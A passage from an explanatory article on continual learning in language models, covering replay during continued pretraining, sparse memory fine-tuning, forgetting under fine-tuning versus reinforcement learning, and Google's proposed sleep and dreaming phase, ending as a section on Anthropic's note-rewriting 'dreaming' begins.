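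These remedies resemble how sleep restores the capacity to learn, according to the synaptic homeostasis hypothesis. L2 regularisation is like the uniform weakening of synapses in the hypothesis's early version. Continual backpropagation is closer to down-selection because it removes the least-used units, but it also adds new random connections, which the hypothesis does not include.

These similarities are in function. The hypothesis describes a daily cycle, whereas these networks can take hundreds or thousands of tasks to decline. Their weights, unlike synapses, have no maximum strength. Switching a network off would not help, because its weights would stay the same. The remedies work a little at each training step, so these networks need no separate sleep phase.

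An artificial sleep phase might still restore plasticity, since noise-driven sleep also weakens most of a network's weights. But Tadros, Bazhenov and their colleagues tested it on at most five tasks in a row, while the networks in the ImageNet experiment were trained on thousands.

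## Periodic retraining of language models on new text

Companies that make general chatbots update their models' weights much less often than ByteDance or Cursor do, so each update may have to cover months of new text.

### Three ways to update a model

A developer with new text can train a model from scratch on old and new text, or continue pretraining the existing model on the new text, usually with some old text mixed in. A third option is fine-tuning, which trains the existing model on a small set of examples, such as a thousand facts the developer wants to add.

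The cost of training a given model is roughly proportional to the number of tokens it processes. Suppose a developer has 10 trillion tokens of old text and 0.5 trillion of new text:

| Method | Calculation | Tokens processed |
|---|---|---:|
| Training from scratch | 10 trillion + 0.5 trillion | 10.5 trillion |
| Continued pretraining, with 10% old text in the mix | 0.5 trillion ÷ 0.9 | 0.56 trillion |
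| Fine-tuning on 1,000 facts, each reworded 64 times | 1,000 × 64 × 64 tokens per rewording | 4 million |

Continued pretraining takes about a nineteenth as much computation as retraining from scratch. If another 0.5 trillion tokens of text become available before each of the next three updates, retraining from scratch every time takes 45 trillion tokens in total, while continued pretraining takes 2.2 trillion. The saving is only worthwhile if the updated model performs about as well as one retrained from scratch.

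### Raising the learning rate again

Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024), in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, tested whether it is. They first had to deal with the learning rate, which developers usually raise to a peak early in training and then lower to about a tenth of that. After the peak, the rate follows a cosine curve:

learning rate = lowest + ½ × (highest − lowest) × (1 + cos(π × share of the decline completed))

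In these experiments the highest rate was 0.0003 and the lowest 0.00003, so halfway down the curve it was 0.000165. A finished model has reached the bottom of the curve, and if training continues at that rate, the model adapts poorly to new text. The researchers therefore used this recipe:

1. Raise the learning rate to its old peak over the first 1% of the new run.
2. Lower it again along the same curve.
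3. Mix old text into the new text throughout.

Larger steps help the model learn the new text but also make it forget more, which is why the recipe needs the old text.

To measure how much old text a model needs, the researchers trained a model with 405 million weights on 300 billion tokens of English and then on 200 billion tokens of German web text. Any old text they added replaced an equal amount of German, so every version took the same amount of computation to update. The table shows the model's average error per token, calculated as in the "dog chased" example. Before the German training, its error on English was 2.17.

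| Share of old text in the German run | Error on English | Error on German |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 3.56 | 1.11 |
| 1% | 2.83 | 1.12 |
| 5% | 2.57 | 1.12 |
| 10% | 2.46 | 1.13 |
| 25% | 2.33 | 1.16 |
| 50% | 2.24 | 1.22 |
| Training from scratch on both | 2.26 | 1.25 |

An error of 2.17 means that the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 11%. Training on German text alone cut this probability to 3%. When old text made up 25% of the training mix, the probability was nearly 10%, and the typical probability for correct German tokens fell only from 33% to 31%. With this mix, the average error across the two languages was the same as after training from scratch.

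Training on a newer collection of English text caused much less forgetting, and 5% old text was enough to bring the average error close to that of full retraining. The same was true of a model with 10 billion weights. The updated model averaged 47.7% on a set of standard tests, compared with 48.0% for a model trained from scratch. But it did much worse on one of them, a multiple-choice exam called MMLU that covers many subjects. It scored 28.8% and the retrained model 37.8%, while guessing would score 25%. Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that the models had seen too little text overall, and cite a later project that used a similar recipe with 60% old text and improved on MMLU. They also report that the Chinese company DeepSeek used 30% old text when it trained one of its models on 6 trillion more tokens to improve its coding.

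Raising the learning rate causes some of the forgetting, even without new material. When the researchers raised the rate and continued training on the same English collection, the error rose by 0.1 at first. With the newer English collection, it rose by 0.35. They propose keeping the rate constant and moderate between updates and lowering it only to finish a version for release. The next update would then start from the copy saved before the rate was lowered. This worked on three successive batches of similar text, but they did not test it on text that changes.

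Ibrahim and colleagues advise developers to update a general model on a mixture of new material from different kinds of sources, because their model did poorly when they trained it on one kind at a time.

### Eleven years of monthly updates

Ibrahim and colleagues mostly studied a single update. Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) tested a long series of updates in *TiC-LM*, using 114 monthly snapshots of the web from May 2013 to July 2024. They trained a model with 3 billion weights on 110 billion tokens from the first snapshot, then updated it once for each of the other 113. In the longer version of the experiment, each update used about 2.9 billion tokens, bringing the total, including the initial training, to 440 billion.

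For comparison, seven models were trained from scratch, about one every two years, each on all the snapshots available at the time. Together they needed 1.16 trillion tokens, 2.6 times the 440 billion used with updating. The saving is much smaller than nineteenfold because the 440 billion tokens include the original training, much of the later text was old, and a comparison model was trained only every two years.

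The best overall balance came from taking half of each month's text from the new snapshot and half from all earlier ones, while lowering the peak learning rate from month to month. On web pages held back from training, this model almost matched the retrained models on older months and did better on current ones. Giving every month an equal share worked less well, because by the hundredth month only 1% of the training text was new. Elastic weight consolidation, which protects the weights that matter most for old material, reduced forgetting much less than replay did.

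When Li and colleagues used the same peak learning rate for every monthly update, the best value was a thirtieth of the original peak, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues returned to the full peak. Li and colleagues think the rates differ because their own updates were smaller and more frequent.

The need for old text also depended on the subject. The scores below show errors on text from around the time of the latest update, relative to a model trained from scratch on all 114 months. Lower is better, and a negative score means the model did better than the one trained from scratch.

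| Subject | No old text | Half old text | Equal share for every month | Retrained every two years |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mathematics questions | 0.030 | −0.008 | −0.025 | −0.028 |
| Manuals for NumPy | 0.070 | 0.038 | 0.038 | 0.008 |
| Programming questions on Stack Overflow | 0.045 | 0.065 | 0.087 | 0.056 |
| Manuals for PyTorch | −0.002 | 0.032 | 0.119 | 0.057 |

The best share of old text to replay when retraining a language model depends on the subject. Old web pages are a good source on NumPy, a programming tool that dates from 1995. Models retrained without replaying them got better at NumPy until 2016 and then gradually got worse. PyTorch, another programming tool, dates from 2016, so pages from before then contain nothing about it, and replaying them uses up training that could have gone to newer pages.

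The models retained some old knowledge without deliberate replay. Their performance on facts from a given month of Wikipedia often peaked years after they had trained on that month's snapshot, probably because later web pages kept repeating the same facts.

### Old pages in new web text

Accidental rehearsal of old text may explain the good results in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (Öncel, Ali and colleagues, 2026). The researchers updated six freely available models with 1 to 8 billion weights, using educational web pages collected after each model's knowledge cutoff. They added no old text on purpose, but only 30% to 40% of the web addresses in their collection were new. The rest had already appeared in earlier snapshots.

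The questions used to test the models came from daily news. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score rose by 0.043 for events after the cutoff and by 0.027 for events before it. Five of the six models improved in each case. Averages over thirteen tests of general ability stayed within 0.01 of their previous values.

These averages conceal a lot of change in individual answers. The model that learned most, OLMo2-7B, went from wrong to right on 26.0% of the true-or-false questions about events before its cutoff, and from right to wrong on 9.3%. Across 191 comparisons, the researchers found this relationship:

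share of answers lost = 0.60 × share of answers gained + 2.5 percentage points

An update that corrects 20% of a model's answers would therefore make about 14.5% wrong that had been right, for a net gain of 5.5 percentage points. These figures probably overstate both learning and forgetting, since a model that guesses on a true-or-false question can change its answer without learning or forgetting anything. Even so, every version that learned a lot also forgot a substantial amount.

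Short updates seem to be enough. Scores levelled off within the first third of training, and 6 billion tokens of carefully selected text worked about as well as 40 billion tokens chosen less strictly. Models that had already trained on the most text for their size tended to gain least, but the evidence for this trend is weak because it comes from only six models, one of which was an exception.

### Why a fact needs many rewordings

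A company may want its model to learn a few internal manuals, which are tiny compared with a web snapshot. *Synthetic continued pretraining* (2024) found that simply continuing to train on such a small collection is ineffective.

A language model retrained on new text may not learn to answer questions about a fact that the text states only once. For example, training on the sentence "In May, Ana Ruiz became head of the Lisbon office" raises the probability of "Lisbon office" after "Ana Ruiz became head of the". A user may instead ask "Who should I contact in Lisbon?" That question uses different words and needs "Ana Ruiz" as the answer, so training on the original sentence may barely change the weights needed to answer it. This is less of a problem for well-known facts because the web states them in many ways, which trains the model to produce them from many starting points.

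Developers can create the variety artificially. *Synthetic continued pretraining* introduces EntiGraph, a method that picks out the people, places and ideas in a small collection of texts and generates new texts about how two or three of them are related. The model then trains on these new texts instead of the originals. *AFCS* (2026) describes other methods, including one that breaks documents into single facts and turns each into questions and answers. Rewording alone may not be enough, since *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) cites an attempt in which training Llama 2 models on paraphrased Wikipedia articles brought no consistent improvement.

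A language model needs many training steps to learn even one wording of one fact. Zhao and Zhu (2026), in *Specialists Learn Faster*, trained small models on invented biographies of 25,000 people, some of whose details changed between 2000 and 2024. They then corrected one fact at a time and counted the steps until the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one. A model with 110 million weights that had seen the biographies in random order needed 88 steps to replace a fact and 59 to learn one about a new person. A model that had seen each person's records in chronological order needed 51 steps to replace a fact and 37 to learn a new one.

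Zhao and Zhu explain the difference with a formula:

steps needed ≈ initial gap ÷ (learning rate × constant × size of the first gradient)

The initial gap measures how much more probable the old answer is than the new one. When replacing a fact, the chronologically trained model began with a gap 1.27 times as large as the other model's, but its gradient was 2.82 times as large, so each step closed more of the gap. However, chronological training left models poor at answering questions about earlier years. Interleaving protects old knowledge, but in these experiments it also made that knowledge slower to correct.

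### Changing only a few weights

Fine-tuning on a few facts takes little compute but can badly damage the model, because the training examples are narrow. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) tried to limit this damage in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* by restricting which weights each fact can change.

Their model has 1.3 billion weights in its ordinary form. In one of its middle layers, they replaced the usual weights with a memory of a million slots, each holding a list of numbers. The model looks up only a small number of slots for each token. However, some slots serve general purposes, such as grammar, and fine-tuning every slot that the model used for a new fact still caused catastrophic forgetting. The researchers therefore gave each slot a score:

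share of lookups in the new material × log( ÷ (background batches that used the slot + 1))

The background was 1,000 batches of ordinary training text. Suppose the model uses two slots equally often for a new fact, but one appears in 500 background batches and the other in only 4. The logarithms are about 0.69 and 5.30, so the rarer slot scores nearly eight times higher. At each step, training changes only the 500 slots with the highest scores and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

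Lin and colleagues taught the model 1,000 trivia facts in sequence, rewording each one to fill a batch of 64. They then measured how far its score had fallen on Natural Questions, a separate test of general knowledge:

| Method | Fall in score on the separate test |
|---|---:|
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 89% |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights (LoRA) | 71% |
| Sparse memory fine-tuning | 11% |

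The sparse method learned at least as many of the new facts as the other methods. It resembles the hippocampus, which is thought to keep similar memories apart. During the update, the method needs no old examples, only a record of which slots ordinary text uses. Lin and colleagues consider this an advantage over replay, which requires a model to rehearse more material as its training data grows.

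The test used only a thousand facts, and the method requires a model with memory slots. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds such slots to pretrained models and reports fast learning with minimal forgetting.

### Training on the model's own answers

Developers also fine-tune models to teach them skills. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce supplied answers. Without replay, which means training on old examples again, this can almost erase an earlier skill. In one experiment in *Why Constrained Updates Still Forget* (2026), accuracy on an old task fell from 100% to 5.4% without replay, but only to 97.8% with it. The model also learned the new task slightly better with replay.

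*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives a mathematical reason for such losses. It analyses a simplified model that can represent both an old and a new behaviour. Supervised training on new examples alone reaches its lowest error when the old behaviour's probability falls to zero, because nothing in the training data favours keeping it.

Reinforcement learning tends to damage a model's older abilities less than supervised fine-tuning does. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, science questions and using software tools. Reinforcement learning improved each new skill while scores on unrelated tests hardly changed. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar levels on the new tasks only by losing older abilities, most sharply in mathematics.

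To find out why, they trained a small network to say whether a handwritten digit was even or odd, counting any digit of the right kind as correct. If the network already answers "4" when it sees a 4, reinforcement learning rewards that answer and has little to change. A supervised example might instead label the same image "0". That is equally correct for this task, but the network has to change much more to produce it. Shenfeld and colleagues measured the change by KL divergence:

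KL divergence = average of log(original probability ÷ new probability)

The average covers the original model's answers to prompts from the new task. It is zero if training leaves the probabilities unchanged. This measure accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in the small network and 71% in the language models.

The researchers then wrote correct labels that were as close as possible to the network's original answers. Supervised training on these labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so the advantage comes from the training examples, not from the algorithm. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama and Qwen models and also concluded that reinforcement learning forgets less because it trains on the model's own outputs.

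Developers can also use a model's own answers for replay, as *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes. In the paper's hardest test, learning a series of tasks lowered scores on the earlier ones by an average of 13.9 points. Replaying the model's own answers reduced this drop to 2.3 points with a replay budget of 1%, and to 0.65 points with a budget of 10%.

Reinforcement learning doesn't prevent all forgetting. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) reports that models can get worse even at the problems they are being trained on, by amounts that vary between models and subjects. Reinforcement learning is also better suited to teaching skills than news. A model that has never encountered a new prime minister's name is very unlikely to produce it by chance, so there is no correct answer to reward unless the developer supplies the name another way.

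### How old a new model's knowledge is

These experiments suggest that frequent updates are technically possible, but the knowledge of released models is still months out of date. The model card for Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* gives a knowledge cutoff of March 2026, but says the model's knowledge may stop at January 2025 in some areas. Google DeepMind's index, *Model cards*, dates the card 2 September 2026. By then, the model's newest information was about five months old, and in some areas it may have been 19 months old.

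A new model release doesn't always include newer knowledge. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* lists the same March 2026 knowledge cutoff as version 3.8, and Anthropic gives one knowledge cutoff for both Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. A company can improve a model's skills through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning without adding a new body of text.

When something important happens after a model's training cutoff, a developer can add it to the model's context. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 is dated July 24, 2026. The model's standing instructions, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, mention a suspension and export controls that came after the cutoff. They describe this notice as the model's only source of information about these events and suggest searching for later developments.

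### The match with human consolidation

Mixing old text with new serves the same function as interleaved replay in complementary learning systems theory. But a sleeping brain starts reactivating an experience within hours, whereas new text may wait months for the next training run. Monthly updates worked well in the experiment by Li and colleagues, so the delay probably has more to do with the cost of testing and releasing a model than with any limit on how often it can learn. During an update, the model learns the new text and rehearses the old text at the same time, with no separate phase like sleep.

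Another difference is that sleep consolidates a person's own experiences, whereas continued pretraining uses text written by millions of people. If a user spends an afternoon explaining a project to a chatbot, the next version may never train on that conversation. Even if it does, the conversation is a tiny part of the training text, and nothing in the training process makes the model especially likely to retain it.

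When engineers retrain a language model, they usually mix in a fixed share of old text, sampled evenly, whereas the brain is more selective about what it rehearses. *When to Review* (2026) proposes a more selective method for language models, based on the spaced repetition that students use with flashcards. Passages the model predicts poorly come back for review sooner than those it predicts well. This avoids needless rehearsal of what the model already knows, but it would also keep bringing back an outdated PyTorch manual that the model predicts poorly, unless the developer removed it.

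People and language models differ most in how they learn from a single event. Someone who hears once that a colleague has moved to Lisbon can answer almost any question about it the same afternoon, before any replay has trained the neocortex. A language model usually needs many training steps before it can answer such questions from its weights.

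## Google's sleep phase for language models

Behrouz and colleagues at Google and Cornell University propose a sleep phase that moves a language model's recent knowledge into longer-lasting weights before the model loses it. They posted their paper in September 2025 and a new version in June 2026. Two of them presented the method to a wider audience in Google Research's *The sleep framework* in October 2026.

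### Blocks that update at different speeds

The sleep phase builds on Hope, an earlier design that *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) introduced to give a model more than the two kinds of memory an ordinary language model has. In an ordinary model, attention layers relate each new token to the ones before it but keep nothing once the context ends. Feedforward layers hold much of what the model learned in training and do not change while the model is in use.

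Hope fills the gap with a chain of feedforward blocks that update their weights on different schedules. Each block adds up the changes that gradient descent computes at each step, then applies them all at its next scheduled update. One block might update every 1,000 steps, the next every 5,000 and the last every 10,000, where a step is roughly one token of input.

The fast blocks adapt quickly, but new material soon overwrites what they hold. The slower blocks may still have the old knowledge, and training can pass some of it back to the fast ones. In *Introducing Nested Learning*, Behrouz and Mirrokni (2025) say the aim is to "mitigate or even completely avoid" catastrophic forgetting.

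*Nested Learning* compares these speeds to brain waves, which range from slow waves in deep sleep to fast ones during perception. The comparison is loose because a brain wave's frequency is how often neurons fire together, while the speed of a block in Hope is how often its weights change.

The full version of Hope also replaces attention with a module that changes its own weights as it processes text. In *Nested Learning*, this module mattered more than the multi-speed blocks on ordinary tests of reasoning. Removing the blocks lowered average accuracy from 58.1% to 57.3%, while preventing one part of the module from adapting to the text lowered it to 55.1%. The argument for using the blocks therefore depends on tests of continual learning.

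Developers can build Hope from a model that has already been pretrained. For some of their tests, the researchers took Llama 3 models with about 3 and 8 billion weights, set the feedforward blocks to update at different speeds, and continued pretraining on 15 billion tokens.

### Consolidation before each update

An update to a fast block can still erase useful knowledge. Behrouz and colleagues therefore start a sleep phase whenever a block is due for an update, to transfer its knowledge to the next slower block first.

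If the fast block updates every 1,000 steps and the slow one every 10,000, the slow block receives knowledge ten times before its own update. If all these transfers went into the same weights, each would damage the earlier ones, so the program gives each transfer separate weights. Each block is a "mixture of experts", a group of smaller networks with a router that chooses which to use for each token. During sleep, the program adds one small expert to the slower block. If the block handles lists of 4,096 numbers and the expert reduces them to 64 numbers in its middle layer, the expert has 2 × 4,096 × 64 weights, or about 524,000, which is 3% of the number in a single full-sized 4,096 × 4,096 layer.

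Consolidation then has four steps:

1. The program calculates the fast block's new weights but doesn't apply them yet.
2. It sets up two versions of the model. The "teacher" is the model as it stands. The "student" has the fast block's new weights, none of that block's temporary experts, and the new expert in the slower block.
3. It trains the student to behave like the teacher, changing only the new expert.
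4. It applies the fast block's update, clears that block's temporary experts so that it can use them again, and puts the new expert into service.

The order matters because the new expert has to learn exactly what the update is about to remove. Suppose the fast block adds 0.5 to the score of the right answer to some question, and the update will cut this to 0.2. The student already has the lower value, so its expert learns to supply the missing 0.3. If the program applied the update first and kept no copy of the old model, there would be no teacher that still added the full 0.5.

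Distillation usually trains a small model to match a large one, but in the version Behrouz and colleagues call "knowledge seeding", the student is slightly larger than its teacher.

### Matching the old model

The student learns from the teacher in two ways. In distillation, the program compares the probabilities that the teacher and student give to each possible next token, and trains the new expert to reduce the difference. Some of the text used for this comes from the teacher and some from the student. The student's text is useful because it contains the kinds of mistakes the student makes, which may never appear in the teacher's text.

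Behrouz and colleagues found that a student trained this way had the teacher's knowledge but often failed to use it. They added an imitation exercise, in which the student is given the beginning of a text by the teacher and continues it. A separate model gives the student a reward of 1 if its continuation means the same as the teacher's, and 0 otherwise. The student also gets a reward for matching the teacher's tokens. If the teacher's continuation has ten tokens and the student's needs two changes to become identical, this second reward is 1 − 2/10 = 0.8. It drops to zero if the number of changes exceeds a set limit.

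Training makes the following sum as large as possible:

(1 − α) × imitation reward − α × disagreement with the teacher

The developer sets α between 0 and 1. If α is 0.5, a student with an imitation reward of 0.9 and a disagreement of 0.1 scores 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.4.

This is a form of generative replay, so the student also learns the teacher's errors. But the transfer changes only the new expert, so it can't overwrite anything the slower block already holds.

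### A model that learns to generate its own lessons

Behrouz and colleagues call the stage after consolidation "dreaming". It builds on SEAL, a method that Zweiger, Pari and colleagues describe in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025). They compare SEAL to a student who rewrites lecture notes before an exam instead of rereading them.

SEAL trains a model to reword new material in the ways that most help it learn. It has an inner loop, in which the model learns from the text it generates, and an outer loop, in which it learns what text to generate.

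In the inner loop, the model receives a passage and generates a list of statements that follow from it. Given "In May, Ana Ruiz became head of the Lisbon office", it might write "The Lisbon office got a new head in May" and "Ana Ruiz runs the office in Lisbon". The program fine-tunes a copy of the model on the passage and the list, then tests the copy with questions about the passage without showing it the text.

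The outer loop is a simple kind of reinforcement learning. For each passage, the model generates five lists and the program trains a copy on each. It then fine-tunes the original model to generate lists like the one that led to the best answers. Zweiger and colleagues did this for two rounds of 50 passages with Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, and tested it on new passages:

| Training on a single new passage | Correct answers without the passage |
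|---|---:|
| None | 32.7% |
| Passage only | 33.5% |
| Passage and the model's own statements, before the outer loop | 39.7% |
| Passage and statements from the larger GPT-4.1 | 46.3% |
| SEAL | 47.0% |

About half of SEAL's gain came from generating any statements at all, and the rest came from the outer loop. After two rounds, the small model improved slightly more from training on its own statements than from training on GPT-4.1's.

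The method is slow because the program has to fine-tune and test a whole model to evaluate each list. This takes 30 to 45 seconds, so evaluating the 500 lists in the two rounds one at a time would take four to six hours. SEAL also needs questions with known answers for every passage it trains on. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could generate these too, while the passage is still in its context.

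SEAL doesn't prevent forgetting either. When Zweiger and colleagues had a model learn passages one after another, its scores on the earlier ones gradually fell.

*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) repeated the single-passage test, but let the model write its own instructions for what to generate instead of always asking for implications. The paper also left the original passage out of the training data for both SEAL and the new method, so the test isn't an exact replication.

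Researchers are interested in self-generated text for more than memory. Zweiger and colleagues cite a projection that by 2028 developers will have trained their largest models on all the text people have made public. Further progress may then depend on models that can generate useful training data.

### How the dreaming stage changes SEAL

Behrouz and colleagues call each self-generated training example a dream. While the model generates one, every router picks an additional expert at random. This brings in knowledge unrelated to the passage, which the researchers hope will expose connections the model would otherwise miss.

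The program also generates more dreams than it can practically test. It keeps the ones with the largest gradients, which would change the model most, along with a few random ones for variety. In one experiment it generated 60 dreams per task and rejected 45, leaving 15, the same number that SEAL tested. Nonsense would also produce large gradients, so the program then tests whether the remaining dreams are useful. As in SEAL, it fine-tunes a separate copy of the model on each dream. A dream earns a reward of 1 if its copy does better on a test and 0 if it doesn't, and the model learns to generate more dreams like the successful ones.

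The paper describes this as self-improvement "without human supervision". That is an overstatement, at least for the experiments with passages, where the model generated its own training material but the questions and correct answers came with the data.

### Questions about new passages

Behrouz and colleagues repeated the SEAL experiment with their full method. In one version, the model learned a single passage. In the other, it learned 200 passages in one training run and then answered all 974 questions about them.

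| Method | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---:|---:|
| No training | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Fine-tuning without dreams | 33.4% | 32.0% |
| SEAL | 46.7% | 43.2% |
| Sleep, two memory levels | 48.1% | 44.3% |
| Sleep, four memory levels | 48.9% | 46.2% |
| Four levels, no selection by gradient | 47.1% | 45.2% |
| Four levels, no random expert | 48.0% | 44.7% |
| Four levels, no dreaming | 35.7% | 36.2% |

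Most of the improvement comes from dreaming. The best version gained 17 points on a single passage with dreaming, but only 3.8 without it. SEAL had already achieved most of the gain from dreaming. The new method beats SEAL by 2.2 points on one passage and by 3 points on 200 passages.

Those last few points are hard to attribute to any one part of the method. Going from two memory levels to four added 0.8 points on one passage and 1.9 on 200, so the extra levels seem to help more when there is more to learn. Without selection by gradient, the four-level version was only 0.4 points ahead of SEAL on a single passage. Chance may also contribute, since a score near 45% on 974 questions has a margin of error of about 3 points either way, although comparing models on the same questions makes the differences somewhat more reliable than that.

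Consolidation without dreaming scored 35.7% on one passage, 2.3 points above plain fine-tuning, and its lead was 4.2 points on 200 passages. But in the original SEAL experiment, a model trained on its own list of statements, without a sleep phase or reinforcement learning, scored 39.7% on one passage. The two experiments had slightly different baselines, but for learning a new passage, generating varied text about it looks more valuable than a careful transfer between fast and slow weights.

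The 200-passage test also doesn't show whether sleeping after each passage would have kept the model from forgetting earlier ones, because the model learned all the passages in a single run. SEAL had trouble when it learned passages one after another.

### Eight puzzles

Both methods were also tested on puzzles from ARC, a test of abstract reasoning. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a transformation, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In SEAL's version of this test, the model chooses how to turn the examples into more training data, for instance by rotating or reflecting them, rather than generating statements. It also picks settings such as the learning rate.

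A Llama model with about a billion weights succeeded on 80% of its attempts with sleep and 72.5% with SEAL. Each method had 40 attempts, five at each of eight puzzles, so the difference is 32 successes against 29, which is weak evidence that one method is better.

The puzzles were also relatively easy, because the researchers had removed any that the model couldn't solve under standard training settings. Zweiger and colleagues report that the model solved all eight with settings chosen by people, a comparison that Behrouz and colleagues leave out. The model has learned to choose its own training settings fairly well, but not yet as well as the people who designed the procedure.

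### Mathematics, and the effect of extra weights

A larger model might do better only because it is larger. Behrouz and colleagues checked this most clearly on competition mathematics, where they tested the consolidation stage without dreaming, using Qwen3-8B. They took problems from two years of AIME, an American school competition, and from the 2025 Harvard–MIT tournament (HMMT), and averaged 16 attempts at each problem.

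They mainly compare their method with on-policy self-distillation, in which a single model acts as both teacher and student. The teacher has a correct solution in its context, and the student learns to match the teacher without having the solution. The last column averages the three scores.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No further training | 73.8% | 68.1% | 42.4% | 61.4% |
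| Supervised fine-tuning | 75.5% | 66.4% | 43.7% | 61.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | 76.4% | 68.1% | 44.9% | 63.1% |
| Self-distillation | 76.6% | 67.4% | 45.1% | 63.0% |
| Self-distillation, with added weights | 77.9% | 68.2% | 45.9% | 64.0% |
| Sleep, without added weights | 78.2% | 67.9% | 44.9% | 63.7% |
| Sleep, without the imitation exercise | 76.8% | 67.9% | 45.0% | 63.2% |
| Sleep | 79.2% | 69.0% | 46.1% | 64.8% |

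Sleep scored 1.7 points higher on average than ordinary self-distillation. Roughly one of those points comes from the added weights, whether measured by adding them to self-distillation or by removing them from sleep. The fairest comparison gives self-distillation the added weights too, and sleep then leads by about 0.8 points. The imitation exercise probably explains much of that lead, since removing the exercise lowered sleep's score by 1.5 points.

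These differences are small. Each AIME set has 30 problems, so 0.8 points is about a quarter of a problem. Averaging over 16 attempts removes some of the luck in a model's answers, but it doesn't make up for having so few problems. AIME also tests reasoning, so the results show that the training method can improve a skill, but not that the model remembers its recent experience.

For the same number of training steps, sleep takes four times as long as supervised fine-tuning. Behrouz and colleagues argue that sleep is still the more efficient way to reach a given score, because fine-tuning took 3.6 to 4.8 times as long to match sleep's score.

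Behrouz and colleagues also discuss a risk in letting a model teach itself. They cite Kim and colleagues, who found that a teacher with access to the solution can train the student to stop expressing uncertainty. The student then improves on familiar problems but can get up to 40% worse on unfamiliar ones. Other researchers found that repeating self-distillation many times can make training collapse. Behrouz and colleagues give this as a reason to consolidate before dreaming, so that recent knowledge is already in protected weights when the model starts to train on its own text. The precaution is sensible, but the mathematics results come from a single run of 100 steps, which is too short to show whether it works over many cycles.

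### Tests that Hope had already passed

The most striking results for continual learning are harder to credit to sleep. In one test, a model receives material on two languages it doesn't know, Manchu and Kalamang, and must translate both into English. An ordinary model does reasonably well when it studies only one of the languages, but when it studies one after the other, its translations are little better than if it had never seen the material. Hope-3, a version of Hope, nearly recovered single-language performance.

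However, *Nested Learning* had already reported a very similar recovery in the same test for a model also called Hope-3, which had no sleep phase. The "3" refers to additional levels of memory in the 2025 paper and to stages of consolidation during sleep in the 2026 paper. The multi-speed blocks may therefore account for most of the recovery.

The same problem affects BABILong, a test in which a model answers questions about facts scattered through a very long text. Both papers report that Hope, after fine-tuning for the task, kept up its performance at 10 million tokens, where rival models failed. The 2025 paper attributes this to the multi-speed blocks, while the 2026 paper attributes it to sleep.

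Text classification provides better evidence, because Behrouz and colleagues included the original Hope as a comparison. The model had to learn new categories in stages, such as 77 kinds of request in messages from bank customers. Hope with consolidation was more accurate than both Hope without it and elastic weight consolidation.

In both papers, models also did better on long documents when they had more memory levels, and worse when the slowest block updated more often. This agrees with complementary learning systems theory, in which the lasting store has to change slowly to preserve existing knowledge.

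### Another group's version of sleep

*Do Language Models Need Sleep?* (Lee, McLeish and colleagues, 2026) describes a different method with almost the same name. A language model slows down as its context grows, because attention compares each new token with everything before it. In this method, the model periodically stops and goes over its recent context several times. It saves the result in "fast weights", which can change while the model is in use, and then clears the stored context. The extra computation happens during these pauses, so it doesn't slow the model's responses between them.

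Their tests include controlled, artificial tasks. They support a basic premise of both projects, that a pause for reprocessing can be a good use of computing time. They don't replicate Google's results, since the method has no added experts, teacher or dreams.

### How far it resembles human sleep

Google's design is closer to the biology than most systems described as "sleep". It has a fast memory store and a slow one, roles that the hippocampus and neocortex are thought to play in the brain, and it moves knowledge from the fast store to the slow one while there is no new input. Unlike continued pretraining, it can also consolidate what a particular model has recently processed, such as a conversation with a user.

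The timing of the model's sleep phase is less like that of human sleep. The program starts a sleep phase after a fixed number of steps. A model with a block that updates every 1,000 tokens would sleep about 100 times while processing a 100,000-token book, which is more like the short bursts of replay in a resting animal than a night's sleep. People also get sleepier the longer they stay awake, but their need for sleep builds over many hours.

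In complementary learning systems theory, the slow store is the neocortex, where old and new memories share synapses. Google's method instead freezes the old weights in its slow store and puts the new knowledge in a separate expert. This avoids interference, but overlap also helps a network generalise. How well separate experts generalise depends on how well the router combines them.

Behrouz and colleagues point out that the expert's weights can be present from the start and stay switched off until a sleep phase needs them. They compare this to a brain of fixed size that forms new connections. The supply of unused experts is still limited. A fast block can clear its temporary experts after passing on their knowledge, but the slowest block has no slower block to pass its knowledge to. In a model that ran for years, the slowest block's experts would accumulate until the developer merged some,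 deleted some or bought more memory.

The researchers compare clearing temporary experts to pruning synapses. But sleep seems to weaken synapses selectively, whereas the program clears all of a block's temporary experts at once.

Dreaming is the part of the model's sleep phase that least resembles human sleep. Behrouz and colleagues associate consolidation with NREM sleep and dreaming with REM sleep, but the evidence that human sleep is divided this way is weak. Their model also keeps the new passage in its context while it dreams, so it has access to outside material that a sleeping person lacks. A program then scores each dream by training a copy of the model on it and checking whether the copy's answers improve on a chosen test, and keeps the dreams that produce the best results. A person may wake up better at something they practised the day before, but human sleep has no comparable process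 of testing copies to select dreams.

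## Agents that reorganise written notes between sessions

Anthropic uses the word "dreaming" for a process that changes only text, unlike Google's sleep phase, which trains new weights. An agent built on Claude keeps notes about its work. Between sessions, a model rereads the notes alongside a record of what happened, corrects them and writes a better set.

### How a dream works

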